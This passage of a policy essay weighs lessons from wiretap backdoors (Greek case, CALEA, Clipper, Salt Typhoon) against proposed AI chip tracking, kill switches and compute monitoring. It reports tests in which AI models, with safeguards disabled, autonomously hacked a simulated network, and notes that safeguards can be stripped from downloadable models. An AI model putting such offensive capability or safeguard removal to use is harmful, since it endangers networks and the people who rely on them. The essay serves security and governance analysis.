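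The biggest change since the Greek case is in what attackers can do. In 2004, rewriting a telephone exchange's software while it was running took rare expertise. In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the results of its hardest hacking test so far. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title compromised it in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

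GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute had turned off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Without defenders, the test is a poor guide to attacks on a company like T-Mobile, whose staff were hunting for intruders, but a better one to attacks on a company like Vodafone Greece, where nobody was looking. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organizations to reassess their resilience, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

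Tests suggest that some targets are still too difficult for AI models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges that require a model to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. A well-built intercept system might be as hard to break as the Elite targets, though the systems known to have been breached probably were not.

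Criminals can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, which they normally can't do with a model that runs on OpenAI's servers. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking, and it found a smaller gap in later tests. The institute cautions that these results don't predict whether downloadable models will match the most recent advances.

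Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws in their own equipment, but this helps only if they fix what they find. Salt Typhoon got in through flaws that were already public. Unless security improves about as fast as attacks do, an access point built in 2027 is probably at higher risk than the telephone cases suggest.

### Who uses the precedent

Few people have argued explicitly from wiretaps to AI models or chips. The Daily Economy cites CALEA to argue against AI transparency laws, but those laws do not create an access point. Khoo and colleagues cite Salt Typhoon to argue against a bill that would cover AI services along with almost everything else online.

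Critics of chip tracking usually cite the Clipper chip or no precedent. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* discusses Clipper but not CALEA or Salt Typhoon. Hoefer (2025) predicts in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that a tracking system would immediately become a cybersecurity vulnerability, but mentions no earlier case. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects to on-chip controls for much the same reason. It also points out that the Commerce Department office that enforces chip export controls is underfunded and uses outdated computer systems, which is a good reason not to store sensitive chip data there.

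Clipper is a strange example for critics to choose, because nobody is known to have gained unauthorized use of its built-in access. The flaw that Blaze found helped users keep the government out, though the Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes it as a way in for unauthorized people. CALEA would support the critics' argument better, since hackers reached the systems it requires. Critics may prefer Clipper because it was a chip and because its opponents won.

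The Center's better argument is that American and allied governments buy the same models that exporters sell abroad, so a flaw in a mandated tracking feature could reveal the location of chips in sensitive military systems. Older chips might keep the flaw long after the manufacturer fixed it in new ones.

Others use the same history to argue for government oversight of AI, or to defend an AI company against the government. In July 2026, Asad Ramzanali told a Senate committee that Salt Typhoon had exposed carriers' security as "a house full of open windows" (*Written Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, 2026). He concluded that the government should make carriers improve their defenses and require tests of AI models before release. An article in the National Law Review uses Clipper to defend an AI company's refusal to remove safety features at the government's request.

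### How safety advocates answer

The most direct reply is *The Chip Security Act*, from the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety. The paper rejects the label "Clipper Chip 2.0". Companies would hold the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. No agency would receive a live feed. Data centers not connected to the internet could use on-site audits instead.

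Keeping the data with companies would make domestic capture harder, but it would do little to stop foreign spies, who took call records from carriers that held them. The group also overstates what the bill rules out when it claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the bill as requiring them, so a company could still add one.

More broadly, inspection doesn't need standing remote access. Inspectors can visit a data center, interview staff or test a model on the company's premises. When they leave, no access point remains for an intruder to find. This is probably the advocates' best reply to the wiretap precedent, but not all of them would accept the limits it implies. *The Closing Window* proposes chips that continually prove their location and stop working if they can't. This standing mechanism could shut down an honest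 owner's chips if it failed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the mechanisms with the strongest verification and enforcement also face the most severe political objections, so the disagreement is unlikely to go away.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that governments would adopt the ambitious chip mechanisms it proposes only if they believed AI was extremely dangerous, and that they would then probably impose some form of oversight anyway. The mechanisms should therefore be compared with cruder oversight rather than with no oversight. This is a good reason to work out safer designs before a crisis, but it doesn't apply to every proposal. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act to stop smuggling, without first agreeing that AI threatens catastrophe.

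Another possible compromise is to report how much computing a customer uses without inspecting the customer's data. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, discusses a 2024 draft rule that would have made American cloud companies report when foreigners trained certain large AI models. Companies already record computing use and customers' names for their own purposes, so reporting them adds no access point. But the reporting requirement also depended on what a model could do, and a company might have to inspect encrypted data to find out. Lu argues that forcing companies to write decryption tools would probably violate the First Amendment, and compares this to the FBI's 2016 attempt to make Apple unlock an iPhone. Lu's distinction between usage figures and customer data is useful for security as well as law, because only a demand for customer data makes a company build a way to access it.

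### Which safeguards answer which failure

| Safeguard | Helps against | Does little against |
|---|---|---|
| Logs that neither intruders nor the agency can edit | Taps that stay hidden for months | Theft completed before anyone reads the log |
| A gatekeeper outside the agency | Improper requests | Intruders who never make a request |
| Storing less data for less time | Theft of call records and old target lists | Live interception |
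| Software updates and strong logins | Break-ins like Salt Typhoon's | People with valid credentials |
| Approval by several key holders | One corrupt or coerced holder | A flaw in equipment they all use |
| A high cost for each use | Surveillance of a whole population | Spying on a few important people |

Cheap measures, such as regular software checks, updates and strong logins, would probably have helped most in Athens and against Salt Typhoon, but they would not have restrained the FBI or the FSB.

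Making each use of the access expensive is a less familiar idea. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler (2019), in *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner*, designed such a scheme for locked phones:

1. Each phone secretly picks a number of other people's phones at random.
2. Police who have the locked phone ask a group of custodians, such as courts, civil-rights organizations and universities, to approve the request. With their approval, the police can learn which phones it picked.
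3. The police find those phones, and each one supplies a digital signature. Enough signatures unlock the phone.

Officers would have to spend time finding strangers and asking for their help, so they could not easily use the scheme in secret or on thousands of phones. A hacker who stole a password would face the same obstacle. However, the scheme would be too slow for many emergencies, and it relies on custodians who can resist government pressure. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler do not support laws that require such access, but they hope to show that governments have alternatives to secret backdoors.

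In 2018, Wright and Varia proposed a scheme in which investigators must solve a computing puzzle to read each message, at a cost that designers could set between $1,000 and $1 million. This could deter mass surveillance. The NSA's system in the Bahamas and a second country processed more than 100 million call events a day, which would have cost over $100 billion a day at $1,000 each. But a foreign intelligence service might still pay $1 million to hear a prime minister discuss a war. The scheme would also make ordinary investigations more expensive. An American wiretap costs nearly $93,000 on average, and reading 93 messages at the lowest price would double that.

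Requiring effort for each use of built-in access would not protect a copy of a model's weights, because a thief needs to take it only once. It might work better for a command that stops AI chips. If someone had to approve the command in person at every data center, a stolen key could not shut down a whole country's chips at once. But a justified shutdown would also take longer, which could make the command useless in an emergency.

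Testing on the company's premises suits model weights better, because the state would need access only occasionally. Visits would be much less convenient for police who want chatbot conversations every day. Inspectors also cannot visit a data center that its owner has hidden.
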